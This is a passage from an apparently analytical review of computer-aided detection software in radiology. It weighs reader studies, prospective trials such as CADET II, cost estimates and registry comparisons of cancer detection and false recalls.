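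Readers with CAD recalled 25 women with cancer whom the original pairs had not, and missed 10 whom the pairs had recalled, for a net gain of 15. Recalls among healthy women rose from 5.7% to 7.7%, an increase of about 200 women, or about 13 more false recalls for each additional cancer.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the prompts, because different people did the two sets of readings, seven years apart. The later readers knew that the set contained extra cancers, and Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that readers may have become more skilled over that time. A careful single reader without CAD might also have beaten the 1996 result. The team regarded its findings as grounds for a randomised trial, which *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* later reported.

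Gilbert and colleagues also found that, in the same films, readers recalled 7% of normal examinations with a prompt and 2% of those without. They recalled 82% of cancers with a correctly placed prompt but only 15% of cancers without one. These differences overstate the influence of the prompts, because both the software and readers are more likely to detect obvious abnormalities. The software correctly prompted 94% of the cancers that the 1996 readers had detected, but only 17% of those found later.

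Results were similar with digital mammography. In *Impact of computer-aided detection systems on radiologist accuracy with digital mammography* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2014), 14 radiologists read 300 examinations with and without Second Look, and 15 radiologists read a different 300 with and without ImageChecker. Half the examinations in each set contained cancer. The average area under the ROC curve rose from 0.71 to 0.72 with each product, which was not a significant change, and the radiologists rarely changed a decision after seeing the prompts. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* (2014), CAD did not significantly change the performance of breast radiologists or of radiologists in training.

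Deep-learning systems have produced larger gains for less experienced readers. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, Goh, Du and colleagues (2025) tested FxMammo, which displays a heatmap and a risk score, on 17 readers in Singapore. The test set contained 500 mammograms, half with cancer. Sensitivity rose by 4.7 percentage points among junior residents and by 8.7 among senior residents, who were in their final year of training. The consultants' gain of 2 points was not significant.

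Goh and colleagues' main outcome, the area under the ROC curve, did not improve significantly for either group of residents. The session with software always came after each reader had interpreted 500 mammograms, which is a good deal of practice for a trainee, so the effect of practice cannot be separated from the software's. FxMammo alone had an area of 0.93, above the 0.88 that senior residents reached with its help, so the readers did not use all the information it offered.

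| Study | Readers | Examinations | Sensitivity, without → with | False positives, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciatto and colleagues | 19 radiologists | 120 | 32.2% → 42.1% | 16.9% → 23.9% |
| Taylor and colleagues, second experiment | 35 mixed readers | 120 | 78% → 81% | 14% → 13% |
| *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* | 7 breast radiologists | 100 | 81.1% → 84.3% | 29.2% → 26.7% |
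| Same study | 13 radiologists in training | 100 | 75.4% → 78.0% | 26.7% → 30.4% |
| Goh and colleagues | 9 junior residents | 500 | 56.9% → 61.6% | 5.4% → 3.7% |
| Same study | 4 senior residents | 500 | 55.4% → 64.1% | 3.3% → 3.3% |
| Same study | 4 consultants | 500 | 68.5% → 70.5% | 4.0% → 3.0% |

The starting sensitivities range from 32% to 81%, mainly because the researchers chose such different cancers. The gains vary less, from 2 to 9 percentage points, excluding the Florence study, which used a favourable scoring rule.

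### Chest X-rays

Chest X-rays are a hard test for CAD because ribs and blood vessels can hide a nodule or resemble one. In *Computer-aided Detection of Lung Cancer on Chest Radiographs* (2010), de Hoop, De Boo and colleagues used X-rays from a Dutch-Belgian lung screening trial. CT scans had revealed 49 cancers in 46 of the participants, and 65 others served as controls. Two radiologists and four residents read each X-ray, then looked at the prompts and revised their answers.

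The software alone detected 61% of the cancers, about as many as the radiologists (63%) and more than the residents (49%). But it placed an average of 2.4 false prompts on each X-ray, ten times the radiologists' rate of false findings. For each reader, it marked between 5 and 16 cancers that the reader had missed, so every reader could have found more cancers by using the prompts.

The six readers rejected 47 of the 59 correct prompts on cancers they had missed. After seeing the prompts, they added 66 findings, of which 12 were cancers. They also withdrew 117 findings that the software had not prompted, including 11 cancers, so the net gain across all six readers was one cancer.

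Of the 117 withdrawals, 106 removed false findings. When de Hoop and colleagues allowed withdrawals, false findings fell and the readers' overall accuracy did not change significantly. When they disallowed them, as the instructions for sequential reading require, the radiologists' sensitivity rose by one point. However, false findings increased and their overall accuracy fell slightly but significantly. The readers benefited from prompts only on the easier cancers, where the residents' accuracy improved.

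Other studies of chest X-rays were more favourable. Steven Schalekamp's group in Nijmegen tested 12 radiologists on 300 X-rays, and AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD can't outpoint second human reader in chest radiography* reports that CAD raised sensitivity for nodules from 64% to 67.8%. Combining two radiologists' readings raised it to 73.1%. *Computer-aided detection improves detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiographs* (2014) reports that CAD also helped radiologists who already had images with the bones digitally removed. That study also used 300 X-rays, of which 111 showed a nodule.

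Deep-learning systems seem to help general physicians most. *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* (2021) tested 18 readers on 312 X-rays, and the general physicians' sensitivity rose from 47% to 60% with the software. In one case in the supplementary material, a physician correctly identified a cancer, then changed the answer because the software missed it.

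Regulators still rely on this design. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026) collects the reader studies behind Japanese approvals. For one nodule product, nine radiologists and nine non-specialists read 320 cases, 67 of them with nodules. With its help, the area under the ROC curve rose to 0.77 for both groups, from 0.72 for the radiologists and 0.70 for the non-specialists.

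### Lung CT

A chest CT scan consists of hundreds of thin slices, and a small nodule may appear on only a few of them. Readers can easily scroll past the nodule, so prompts can help more than they can on a single X-ray.

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven reader studies from 2010 to 2022, covering 805 patients and both older CAD and deep-learning systems. Only three studies reported enough data to combine, and in these, assistance raised sensitivity by 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 11 to 18. Singh and colleagues warn that this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats repeated readings of the same scans by the same people as independent.

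False positives rose in four of the five studies that reported them, by 0.05 to 1.86 per scan. Radiologists took about 78 seconds longer when they used the software after their own reading, but the estimate was too imprecise to establish an increase.

These sensitivities measure the detection of nodules, most of which are harmless. Sensitivity improved by 16 points for the smallest nodules, roughly those up to 5 millimetres, and by 13.5 points for medium ones. Screening guidelines now concentrate on nodules larger than 6 millimetres, because smaller ones are very unlikely to be cancer and do not change treatment. Detecting more of the smallest nodules therefore raises a reader's measured sensitivity but may not help patients. Singh and colleagues also cite a comparison in which AI raised residents' detection from 64% to 77%, left senior radiologists' detection largely unchanged and led to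 more recommendations for follow-up scans.

False prompts remain common, including in more recent products. In *Performance of computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in low-dose CT*, which used 400 screening scans, CAD produced 3.7 findings per scan that an expert panel judged to need no further evaluation, compared with 0.5 for the readers. *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* (2026) compared two commercial systems with two radiologists on routine scans of 102 patients. The radiologists detected 90 to 94% of the nodules and masses, with 1.6 to 3.6 false positives per scan, while the systems detected 80 to 89%, with 5.3 to 8.0 false positives per scan.

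### CT colonography

In CT colonography, readers search CT scans of the bowel for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. In a study published in 2006, Steve Halligan's group had ten radiologists read scans of 107 patients. With CAD, each radiologist detected 12 more polyps on average. Sensitivity per patient rose significantly for seven of the ten, and specificity fell significantly for one.

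Abraham Dachman and colleagues ran a larger test in 2010, with 19 readers and 100 patients. CAD raised sensitivity for patients with polyps of at least 6 millimetres from 47% to 52% and lowered specificity by 2.5 percentage points. Even with CAD, readers missed nearly half of the patients with polyps of that size. The area under the ROC curve for individual segments of the colon rose from 0.74 to 0.76, a small but significant gain. Readers therefore became slightly better at telling segments with polyps from those without, rather than just more willing to report polyps.

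*How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (2022) is less favourable, citing a review by Daniele Regge and Halligan among publications that found no improvement in diagnostic accuracy. The two trials suggest a modest benefit for the colon, closer to the results for lung CT than to those for mammography.

### What the test setting changes

An enriched case set makes readers more alert. Ciatto and colleagues expected readers who know they are taking a test to recall more people, with and without cancer. The Florence results fit this. The original readers had cleared every woman in the set, but the 19 radiologists reading without prompts recalled 32% of those with cancer and 17% of those without. These new readers, who were looking out for cancer, found many more of the missed cancers on their own than the prompts then added.

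It is unclear which way this biases the estimated benefit of CAD. Ciatto and colleagues argued that alert readers miss less, so prompts have fewer oversights to correct in a test, and the test understates the value of prompts. De Hoop and colleagues similarly noted that the readers in their chest X-ray study knew they were looking for nodules, whereas radiologists in practice may search less thoroughly when an X-ray is ordered for a cough or before an operation.

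A false recall in a test does not bring a woman back for a biopsy or take up a clinic's time. The readers in Gilbert's study knew that nobody would act on their recommendations. Such readers may follow doubtful prompts that they would dismiss at work, which would exaggerate both the extra cancers detected and the extra false recalls.

Readers in a test may also do worse than they would in a clinic. In the Singapore set, 248 of the 250 cancers had originally been rated suspicious or highly suggestive of malignancy, yet the consultants identified only 68.5% of them without the software. Further tests may have informed the original ratings, which could explain part of the difference. But if the consultants also missed cancers because they made less effort or had less information during the study, the software could appear to help by making up for a disadvantage they wouldn't have in an ordinary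 clinic.

Enrichment also distorts the balance between benefit and harm. In the Florence test, CAD produced two extra false recalls for each extra cancer. Ciatto and colleagues worked out what the gain would mean for a whole screening programme. Screening in Florence missed about 25% of cancers, of which 11.9% were false negatives and 26.1% showed minimal signs. The rest had been invisible. CAD had raised sensitivity by 12.4 points for false negatives and by 8.4 points for minimal signs, so the expected gain was

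0.25 × (0.119 × 12.4 + 0.261 × 8.4) ≈ 0.9 percentage points.

With 5 cancers per 1,000 women, that is one extra cancer found in about 22,000 examinations. If the false recall rate also rose by 7 percentage points, as it did in the test, there would be about 1,500 more false recalls for each extra cancer found. If it rose by the same proportion from a more usual starting rate of 8%, there would be about 700.

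These figures are probably too pessimistic, because they exclude cancers that CAD might reveal earlier than the next screen would. The recall figures from Gilbert's study include such cancers and imply about 13 false recalls for each extra cancer found, though the study compared different readers. The gap between 13 and 1,500 shows that tests on archived images can establish little about the trade-off in a clinic.

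Short experiments also cannot show how readers change with experience. De Hoop's readers practised on five cases, and most of Ciatto's had only a brief demonstration. Taylor and colleagues thought readers might make better use of prompts if they had longer to get used to them, but long use could also make their first look less careful.

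## Prospective studies in working clinics

From 2001, researchers also tested CAD on women who were waiting for their screening results. In these prospective studies, a recall led to real further tests, and cancer was as rare as it is in ordinary screening. One design compares a reader's decisions before and after seeing the prompts, and the other compares one reader using CAD with two readers without it.

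### The same reader before and after the prompts

In sequential reading, the radiologist makes one decision before seeing the prompts and another afterward, so researchers can count the cancers and recalls that appear only in the second. Because both decisions come from the same person looking at the same images, differences between women or between radiologists cannot explain the result. For this reason, Levman (2013), in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, considers this a sound way to measure what CAD adds. The paper lists twelve such studies, although one appears twice and at least two used archived images.

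In the earliest study listed, Freer and Ulissey (2001) screened 12,860 women in a year at a community breast centre in Plano, Texas. They found 41 cancers on the first look and eight more with the prompts, an increase of 19.5%. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, or by about 150 women. The share of biopsies that found cancer stayed at 38%. Early-stage cancers rose from 73% to 78% of the total, which implies that all eight extra cancers were early-stage.

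Freer told RSNA's annual meeting that the study had not confirmed the fear that CAD would raise recalls too much, according to AuntMinnie's *Microcalcifications can't escape CAD-enhanced mammography*. Recalls still rose by 18%, about as much as detection. The article also reports that 27% of the women were having a baseline examination. A woman's first mammogram can reveal cancers that have built up over several years, so the software probably had more to find in this study than it would have had among women who were screened regularly.

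Later studies found smaller gains. At Stanford University Hospital, Robyn Birdwell's group used ImageChecker on 8,682 women, which raised the number of cancers detected from 27 to 29, an increase of 7.4%. Health Imaging's *Study: R2 CAD system helps improve breast cancer detection* describes this as the first published prospective study of its kind in an academic medical centre.

*Screening mammograms* (Morton, Whaley and colleagues, 2006) covered 21,349 mammograms from 18,096 women. Before seeing the prompts, the radiologists recalled 2,101 women and found 105 cancers. After seeing them, they recalled another 199 women, carried out 21 more biopsies and found eight more cancers, an increase of 7.6%.

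Ko and colleagues (2006) used MammoReader on 5,016 mammograms over 26 months. With CAD, the recall rate rose from 12% to 14%, or about 100 more women, and the number of cancers detected rose from 43 to 45. Three more women developed cancer within a year, so sensitivity rose from 90% (43 out of 48) to 94%. Specificity was 99% with and without CAD, but that figure seems to be based on unnecessary biopsies rather than recalls, since the radiologists recalled about one woman in seven.

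Dianne Georgian-Smith's group in Boston found no gain from the prompts. In *Blinded comparison of computer-aided detection with human second reading in screening mammography* (2007), the first reader found 13 cancers in 6,381 mammograms without aid. The prompts led the same reader to recall 30 more women, three of whom had a biopsy, and none had cancer. A second radiologist, who knew the first reader's findings but had not seen the prompts, then looked for anything the first had overlooked and recalled 34 more women, two of whom had cancer. The software had marked both cancers, but the first reader had dismissed the prompts.

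| Study | Examinations | Cancers, first look → after prompts | Recall rate, first look → after prompts | Extra recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freer and Ulissey | 12,860 | 41 → 49 | 6.5% → 7.7% | about 150 |
| Morton and colleagues | 21,349 | 105 → 113 | 9.8% → 10.8% | 199 |
| Ko and colleagues | 5,016 | 43 → 45 | 12% → 14% | about 100 |
| Georgian-Smith and colleagues | 6,381 | 13 → 13 | 7.4% → 7.9% | 30 |

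Across these four studies, the prompts led readers to find 18 more cancers and make about 480 more recalls, or roughly 26 false recalls for each extra cancer. Estimates of that ratio from archived images had ranged from 13 to 1,500. The clinics found one extra cancer in about every 2,500 examinations.

The gains range from nothing to almost 20%, but the studies involved so few cancers that chance could account for much of the spread. If CAD added, on average, one cancer for every ten that a reader finds, a study with 13 cancers would have about a one in four chance of showing no gain. Both of the larger studies found eight extra cancers, a number compatible with a true average anywhere from about three to 16.

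In a conference talk reported in AuntMinnie's *CARS flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* (2011), Robert Nishikawa said that CAD can only help with cancers that radiologists miss, probably fewer than one per 1,000 women screened. Studies of CAD therefore need to be at least five times as large as other screening studies. Georgian-Smith's group calculated that it would take more than 24,000 examinations to show a difference between CAD and a second radiologist (Yee, *CAD vs. radiologist second reads*, 2007).

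Nishikawa pooled seven sequential studies and found 9.3% more cancers and 12.4% more recalls with CAD. The share of recalled women who had cancer fell from 5.0% to 4.9%. Only the increase in recalls was statistically significant, although resampling gave a range of 6.3% to 12.9% for the increase in cancers.

Many of the extra cancers would have been found anyway, at the next screen or when they caused symptoms. Nishikawa therefore argued that the benefit of CAD is earlier detection, which tumour size and stage measure better than the number of cancers does. However, earlier detection does not always help. Both extra cancers in Ko's study were in situ, meaning that the abnormal cells had not spread into surrounding tissue. The most common type, ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), is confined to the milk ducts and may never become invasive.

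### Correct prompts that readers overruled

Khoo, Taylor and Given-Wilson (2005) tested CAD on 6,111 women in the British screening programme. The readers were seven radiologists and five other specially trained staff. Single readers working without prompts missed 12 cancers. The software correctly prompted nine of the 12, but the readers overruled seven of those prompts, so CAD helped them find only two of the missed cancers.

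The software marked 75% of the missed cancers, close to the 77% in the study that supported ImageChecker's approval. But readers dismissed most of the correct prompts, so CAD prevented only 17% of the misses.

A single reader's sensitivity was 90.2% alone and 91.5% with CAD, while double reading reached 98.4%. Unlike a prompt, a second reader could independently judge a lesion that the first had dismissed.

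However, the figure for double reading overstates its sensitivity. Khoo's team had not yet followed the women for three years, so they calculated sensitivity as the share of already known cancers that each method found. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* calls this relative sensitivity. Double reading had found nearly all of those cancers, so its score was bound to be high. A cancer that both readers missed would lower the score only if it had been found in some other way.

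In the same review, Swedish researchers rated the study's quality as low, partly because of the incomplete follow-up and because it was unclear whether the readers were blinded. They reported no statistically significant difference in sensitivity between single reading with CAD and double reading, but the recall rate was significantly higher with CAD (6.1% versus 5.0%).

These weaknesses do not affect the count of overruled prompts, and the other studies contain similar cases. Georgian-Smith's first readers dismissed correct prompts on two cancers that a colleague then caught. In Ko's study, a radiologist dismissed a cancerous mass that the software had detected. Yee's article shows the mammogram of a 76-year-old woman with an invasive cancer at the site of an old biopsy. The software marked the area, but neither the first nor the second reader recognised the cancer.

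### What a before-and-after comparison leaves out

Suppose a group of women has C cancers. A reader recalls F of them at the first look and adds P more after seeing the prompts. Measured sensitivity goes from F/C to (F + P)/C, and it cannot fall because P cannot be negative.

A reader in a clinic could also drop a correct suspicion because the software placed no prompt there. If D is the number of cancers lost in this way, sensitivity with CAD is really

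(F + P − D)/C,

and CAD does harm whenever D is larger than P. The rules for sequential reading forbid readers to drop a finding for this reason, so a study that follows them sets D to zero. It cannot detect harm from missing prompts, however common that harm may be in ordinary use.

The gain in Morton's study depends heavily on D. The software correctly prompted 86 of the 113 cancers. If those 86 include the eight that the radiologists found only after seeing the prompts, the software failed to prompt 27 of the 105 cancers they had found on the first look. If the radiologists had dropped eight of those 27, there would have been no gain. In Ko's study, the software missed eight cancers that the radiologist had found, and losing two of them would have cancelled the gain. In de Hoop's chest X-ray test, where readers could withdraw findings, such losses cancelled all but one of the cancers gained.

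The rule also hides a possible benefit of CAD, because readers cannot withdraw false alarms that CAD might have helped them dismiss.

Even useless software could appear to help under this design, because random prompts would send readers back to the images, and any cancer they noticed on the second look would count as a gain from CAD. A pooled gain whose range excludes zero, such as Nishikawa's, is therefore weaker evidence than it would be in a study where sensitivity could have fallen. A fairer test would have readers look twice at every mammogram, but show them prompts on the second look for only half of the mammograms.

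### How careful is the first look?

The formula also assumes that CAD does not change F. Nishikawa warned that a busy radiologist who knows that prompts will follow may only glance at the mammogram at first and read it carefully afterwards. A radiologist who would find 80 out of 100 cancers without software might hurry with CAD, find 74 at first and add six after seeing the prompts. The study would record a gain of 8%, although the radiologist would have found 80 cancers either way.

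Taking part in a study could also make radiologists more careful. Nishikawa pointed out that they would not want colleagues to read in a journal how many cancers the software had caught after they missed them. If the radiologist in the example reads more carefully and finds 86 cancers at the first look, fewer remain for the prompts to reveal, and the study understates how much CAD would help in ordinary practice. Nishikawa thought the published studies could not show whether either bias was present.

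Archived images allow a partial test. *What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* compares readers' unaided performance in a separate session with their first look in a sequential session, before the prompts appeared. In the larger of its two datasets, 19 readers searched CT colonography scans of 100 patients for polyps. Their sensitivity was 46.6% in the separate session, 48.7% at the first look of the sequential session and 52.1% after seeing the prompts. The measured gain from CAD was therefore 3.4 percentage points with the first look as the baseline and 5.5 with the separate session as the baseline. Three radiologists reading 200 chest X-rays showed a similar but smaller difference.

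The readers thus did slightly better when they knew that prompts would follow. But they were taking a test, without the time pressure of waiting patients. The experiment gives little reason to fear that readers in a study will look less carefully at first because they expect prompts, but it does not show what happens after years of routine use.

### CADET II: one reader with CAD against two

Fiona Gilbert's team followed its rereading of mammograms from 1996 with a randomised trial, the Computer-Aided Detection Evaluation Trial II (CADET II). It ran at three screening centres in England in 2006 and 2007 and included 31,057 women. The 27 readers were 17 radiologists, two breast clinicians and eight radiographers. All had at least six years' experience, read more than 5,000 examinations a year and had four days of training with the software, a later version of ImageChecker.

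In the trial, 1,152 women had double reading only, 1,182 had a single reading with CAD only, and the remaining 28,723 had both, from different readers (AuntMinnie, 2008). Gilbert (2008) explains in *CADET 2 results/computer-aided detection update* that the team randomised whole batches of films from screening sessions to these three groups, in a ratio of 1:1:28. When the two readers in a double reading disagreed, a third reader or a pair of readers arbitrated, according to NEJM Clinician.

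The main comparison used only the group that had both kinds of reading. Its 28,204 women with usable results had 227 detected cancers:

| | Double reading found it | Double reading missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading with CAD found it | 170 | 28 | 198 |
| Single reading with CAD missed it | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| Total | 199 | 28 | 227 |

Double reading found 87.7% of the cancers and single reading with CAD found 87.2%. The tumours that only one method detected were similar in type, size and grade. The table shows zero cancers missed by both methods because the researchers did not yet have complete follow-up. Both sensitivities are therefore too high, though complete follow-up would hardly change the difference between them.

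Matching made the comparison much more precise. If the team had divided the same women into two groups, each method would have found about 100 cancers, and chance alone could easily have produced a gap of 25 or more. Because the team applied both methods to the same women, the 170 cancers that both methods found don't affect the difference. It depends only on the other 57, of which one method found 29 and the other 28.

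The two small groups had 12 and 8 cancers, far too few to compare, and the difference was well within chance. The groups may have kept readers alert, since a reader using CAD could not always count on colleagues to catch a miss. Nishikawa praised a similar precaution in Gilbert's work, where readers received no prompts for a small share of cases and knew that some results would depend entirely on their own reading.

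Single reading with CAD recalled 3.9% of women and double reading 3.4%, a difference of roughly 150 women in the matched group. This difference was statistically significant, unlike the difference in cancers detected. The extra recalls lowered the share of recalled women who had cancer from 21.1% to 18.0%. Double reading included arbitration to weed out doubtful recalls and single reading with CAD did not, so the software may not have caused the increase. Gilbert told AuntMinnie that clinics using CAD should add arbitration to keep recalls down.

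### What equivalence does not show

*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* concludes that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to double reading. The result supports this for experienced British readers, but the confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity is wide, at about 7 percentage points in either direction. The trial is therefore compatible with single reading with CAD missing about 16 more of the 227 cancers than double reading, or finding about 15 more.

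The paper also concludes that CAD could improve detection where only one person reads each mammogram, as in the United States. The trial did not test this, because it had no group with one unaided reader. Single readers using CAD found 198 of the 227 cancers, but the trial cannot show whether they would have found fewer without the prompts (say, 180) or the same number.

Drug trials face the same difficulty. Doing as well as an old drug shows that a new drug works, but only if the old drug would have beaten a placebo in the same patients. In CADET II, double reading was the equivalent of the old drug, and a single unaided reader would have been the equivalent of the placebo.

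Earlier research found that double reading increased cancer detection by 4 to 14%, according to AuntMinnie's report on the trial. If that held in CADET II, a single reader without CAD would have found between 175 and 191 cancers, and the prompts would account for 7 to 23 of the cancers found with CAD. But the benefit of a second reader depends on who the readers are and how they settle disagreements. Arbitration can reject a correct recall as well as a false one, which would make it easier for a single reader with CAD to match double reading.

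Khoo's study is a reason for caution because, in the same national programme, CAD closed only a small part of the gap between one reader and two, whereas in CADET II no gap remained. Better software, more experienced readers, longer training or the effect of arbitration could explain the difference. CADET II cannot separate these explanations because it had no unaided single reading for comparison.

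The types of cancer found are weak evidence that the software made a difference. The CADET II researchers later reviewed the 227 cancers and found that the software had correctly prompted all of the microcalcifications and 87% of the masses. It had prompted only half of the cancers that appeared as distortions in the pattern of breast tissue, and double reading had found more of these than single reading with CAD had. Readers may have been relying on the prompts, or distortions may simply benefit more from a second opinion. Distortions made up only 6% of the cancers, about 14 cases.

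The Swedish review searched for studies that compared one reader plus CAD with two readers in real screening. From 1,049 abstracts, it selected four studies: CADET II, Khoo's, Georgian-Smith's and a retrospective American comparison by Gromet. Only CADET II was good enough to enter the final assessment, and the reviewers still judged the evidence insufficient. They doubted that CADET II's results would apply to less experienced readers or to digital mammography, and noted that none of the four studies had compared survival.

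### The cost of replacing a reader

Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues (2011), in *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*, used the CADET II results to estimate what the British programme would save by replacing one of its two readers with CAD. Since the two methods found almost the same number of cancers, the main calculation compared only their costs. For a screening unit of average size, the changes per 1,000 women were:

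| Item | Change in cost with CAD |
|---|---|
| Readers' time | −£1,176 |
| Equipment and upgrades | +£496 |
| Maintenance | +£148 |
| Training | +£20 |
| Further tests for extra recalls | +£764 |
| Total | about +£253 |

The largest added cost came from recalling five more women per 1,000, at an average of £153 each. Small units would have paid about £590 more per 1,000 women than with double reading, because they would have spread the price of the equipment over fewer examinations.

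The result depended on the assumptions. CAD would have saved money if all the readers had been radiologists, whose time costs more. It would also have saved money in all but small units if the difference in recall rates had been 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.5. Guerriero and colleagues left out the cost of arbitration, which made double reading look cheaper. But they also assumed that a reader takes no longer with CAD than without it, although someone has to examine every prompt. When they published in 2011, the British programme had not introduced single reading with CAD, and most of its units still used film and double reading.

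## Registry comparisons and pooled reviews

In a sequential study, a reader cannot find fewer cancers with CAD than at the first look without it. Registry studies can detect a fall in sensitivity as well as a rise. They compare mammograms that radiologists read with CAD in ordinary practice to others read without it, and link both sets to later cancer diagnoses. The radiologists follow no study protocol for using the prompts. But the two sets come from different women, and often from different years, clinics or radiologists, so something other than the software may explain a difference.

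### Two practices before and after adoption

In 2004, David Gur's group at the University of Pittsburgh published a comparison of 115,571 screening mammograms read by 24 radiologists, 56,432 without CAD and 59,139 with it. Diagnostic Imaging reports that neither cancer detection nor recalls changed significantly, even among highly experienced breast radiologists. Nishikawa later put the increase in cancers detected at 1.7%, according to AuntMinnie.

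Even in a study this large, chance alone could shift the comparison by nearly 20% in either direction, since at about 4 cancers per 1,000 mammograms each half of the data would contain around 230. Gur's result is therefore compatible with the gains of 5 to 10% in several sequential studies, and also with a loss of the same size. In *Computer-aided detection of breast cancer*, an editorial on the study, Elmore and Carney pointed out how difficult it is to move from the enriched tests behind FDA approval to screening in practice.

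Tommy Cupples's group in Columbia, South Carolina, reported a much better result in 2005. According to Diagnostic Imaging, cancer detection rose by 16.1% with CAD over two years, and detection of invasive cancers of 1 centimetre or less rose by 164%. The average age at diagnosis fell by 5.3 years. Ridley (2005), in *CAD boosts outcomes in regional screening program*, quotes the group's conclusion that CAD improved detection of the kinds of cancer it was designed to find.

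Earlier detection cannot explain such a large fall in age, because a woman whose cancer is found one screen sooner is only a year or two younger at diagnosis. The extra cancers were about 14% of those found with CAD, so the women who had them would need to be about 38 years younger than the others to lower the average by 5.3 years on their own. The fall was probably due to differences between the women screened in the two periods, or largely to chance. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the gain in detection was not statistically significant and faded in the second year.

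### Fenton's 2007 study

In April 2007 Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published the study that made CAD a public controversy. They linked mammography records from 43 facilities in three states to cancer registries. Seven of the facilities adopted ImageChecker between 1998 and 2002 and used it for 18 months on average. Ridley (2007), in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*, reports the main results, and the full comparison was as follows:

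| | 36 facilities that never used CAD | 7 adopters, before CAD | 7 adopters, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 313,259 | 84,900 | 31,186 |
| Specificity | 89.2% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Sensitivity | 83.7% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Recall rate | 11.2% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 14.3 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Invasive cancers detected per 1,000 | 3.71 | 2.98 | 2.63 |
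| DCIS detected per 1,000 | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.57 |

At the seven facilities that adopted CAD, the fall in specificity and the 19.7% rise in biopsies were statistically significant. The rise in sensitivity was not, because only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer. Fenton's group calculated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD, to adequately measure the effect on sensitivity.

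The total detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 cancers per 1,000. Sensitivity rose mainly because fewer cancers were diagnosed in the year after a negative screen, about 0.8 per 1,000, down from 1.0. The CAD-period figure represents only 25 women.

Fenton's group estimated that CAD caused about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer. They appear to have treated the uncertain gain in sensitivity as real. Recalls rose by 31 per 1,000 and cancers detected by 0.05 per 1,000, which would mean about 600 recalls for each additional cancer. The four sequential studies had implied about 26 recalls per additional cancer.

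The researchers also compared ROC curves across all 43 facilities, adjusting for differences between patients, radiologists and facilities. The area under the curve was significantly lower with CAD (0.871) than without it (0.919). This implies that radiologists using CAD were worse at telling women with cancer from those without, not just more willing to recall.

### A favourable comparison from Charlotte

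Matthew Gromet of Charlotte Radiology, a large practice in North Carolina, published contrary results in 2008. The practice used double reading until 2003, when it switched to single reading with CAD. Yee (2008), in *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, gives the results for 231,221 mammograms from 2001 to 2005. The same nine radiologists did the first readings in the earlier period and the CAD readings in the later one, so differences between readers cannot explain the outcome.

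| | First reader alone | Double reading | Single reading with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 81.4% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Recall rate | 10.2% | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 4.1% | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 4.12 | 4.46 | 4.20 |

Sensitivity was 9 percentage points higher with CAD than for a first reader alone, and there were only 4 more recalls per 1,000 women. But the detection rate rose by just 2%.

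Part of this gap comes from a difference in how misses were counted in the two periods. The published rates imply that first readers missed about 106 cancers in the double-reading period. Second readers caught 38 of them, and 68 were found later. In the CAD period nobody read the mammograms a second time, so a miss counted only if the cancer was found during follow-up, as about 53 were. Without the 38 cancers that second readers caught, the first readers' sensitivity would have been 87%, and the advantage of CAD about 3 percentage points instead of 9. Some of those 38 would have been found during follow-up if there had been no second reading, so the true advantage probably lies between these two figures.

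Gromet's result remains more favourable than Fenton's, particularly on recalls. It comes from a practice that audited its results closely and whose radiologists each read about 9,500 mammograms a year, so it may show what very experienced readers can do with CAD.

### Larger samples and older women

Fenton, Abraham and colleagues (2011) returned to the question in *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*, using more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 1998 to 2006. Of the 90 facilities, 25 had adopted CAD and used it for an average of 28 months. NEJM Clinician reports that 1,013 women with cancer had been screened with CAD, over six times as many as in the first study.

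MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011) reports the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and an odds ratio of 1 means that CAD made no difference. After adjustment for patient characteristics, hormone therapy, registry and year, the ratios with CAD were:

| Outcome | Odds ratio with CAD | Statistically significant? |
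|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.87 | Yes |
| Positive predictive value | 0.89 | Yes |
| Sensitivity, all cancers | 1.06 | No |
| Sensitivity, invasive cancers | 0.96 | No |
| Sensitivity, DCIS | 1.55 | No |
| Cancer detection | 1.01 | No |
| Invasive cancer at stage I instead of later | 0.97 | No |
| Invasive tumour of 15 mm or less | 0.92 | No |

The harm was much smaller than in 2007. At the adopting facilities, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4% and the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, or 5 more recalls per 1,000 women. The apparent gain in sensitivity also nearly disappeared.

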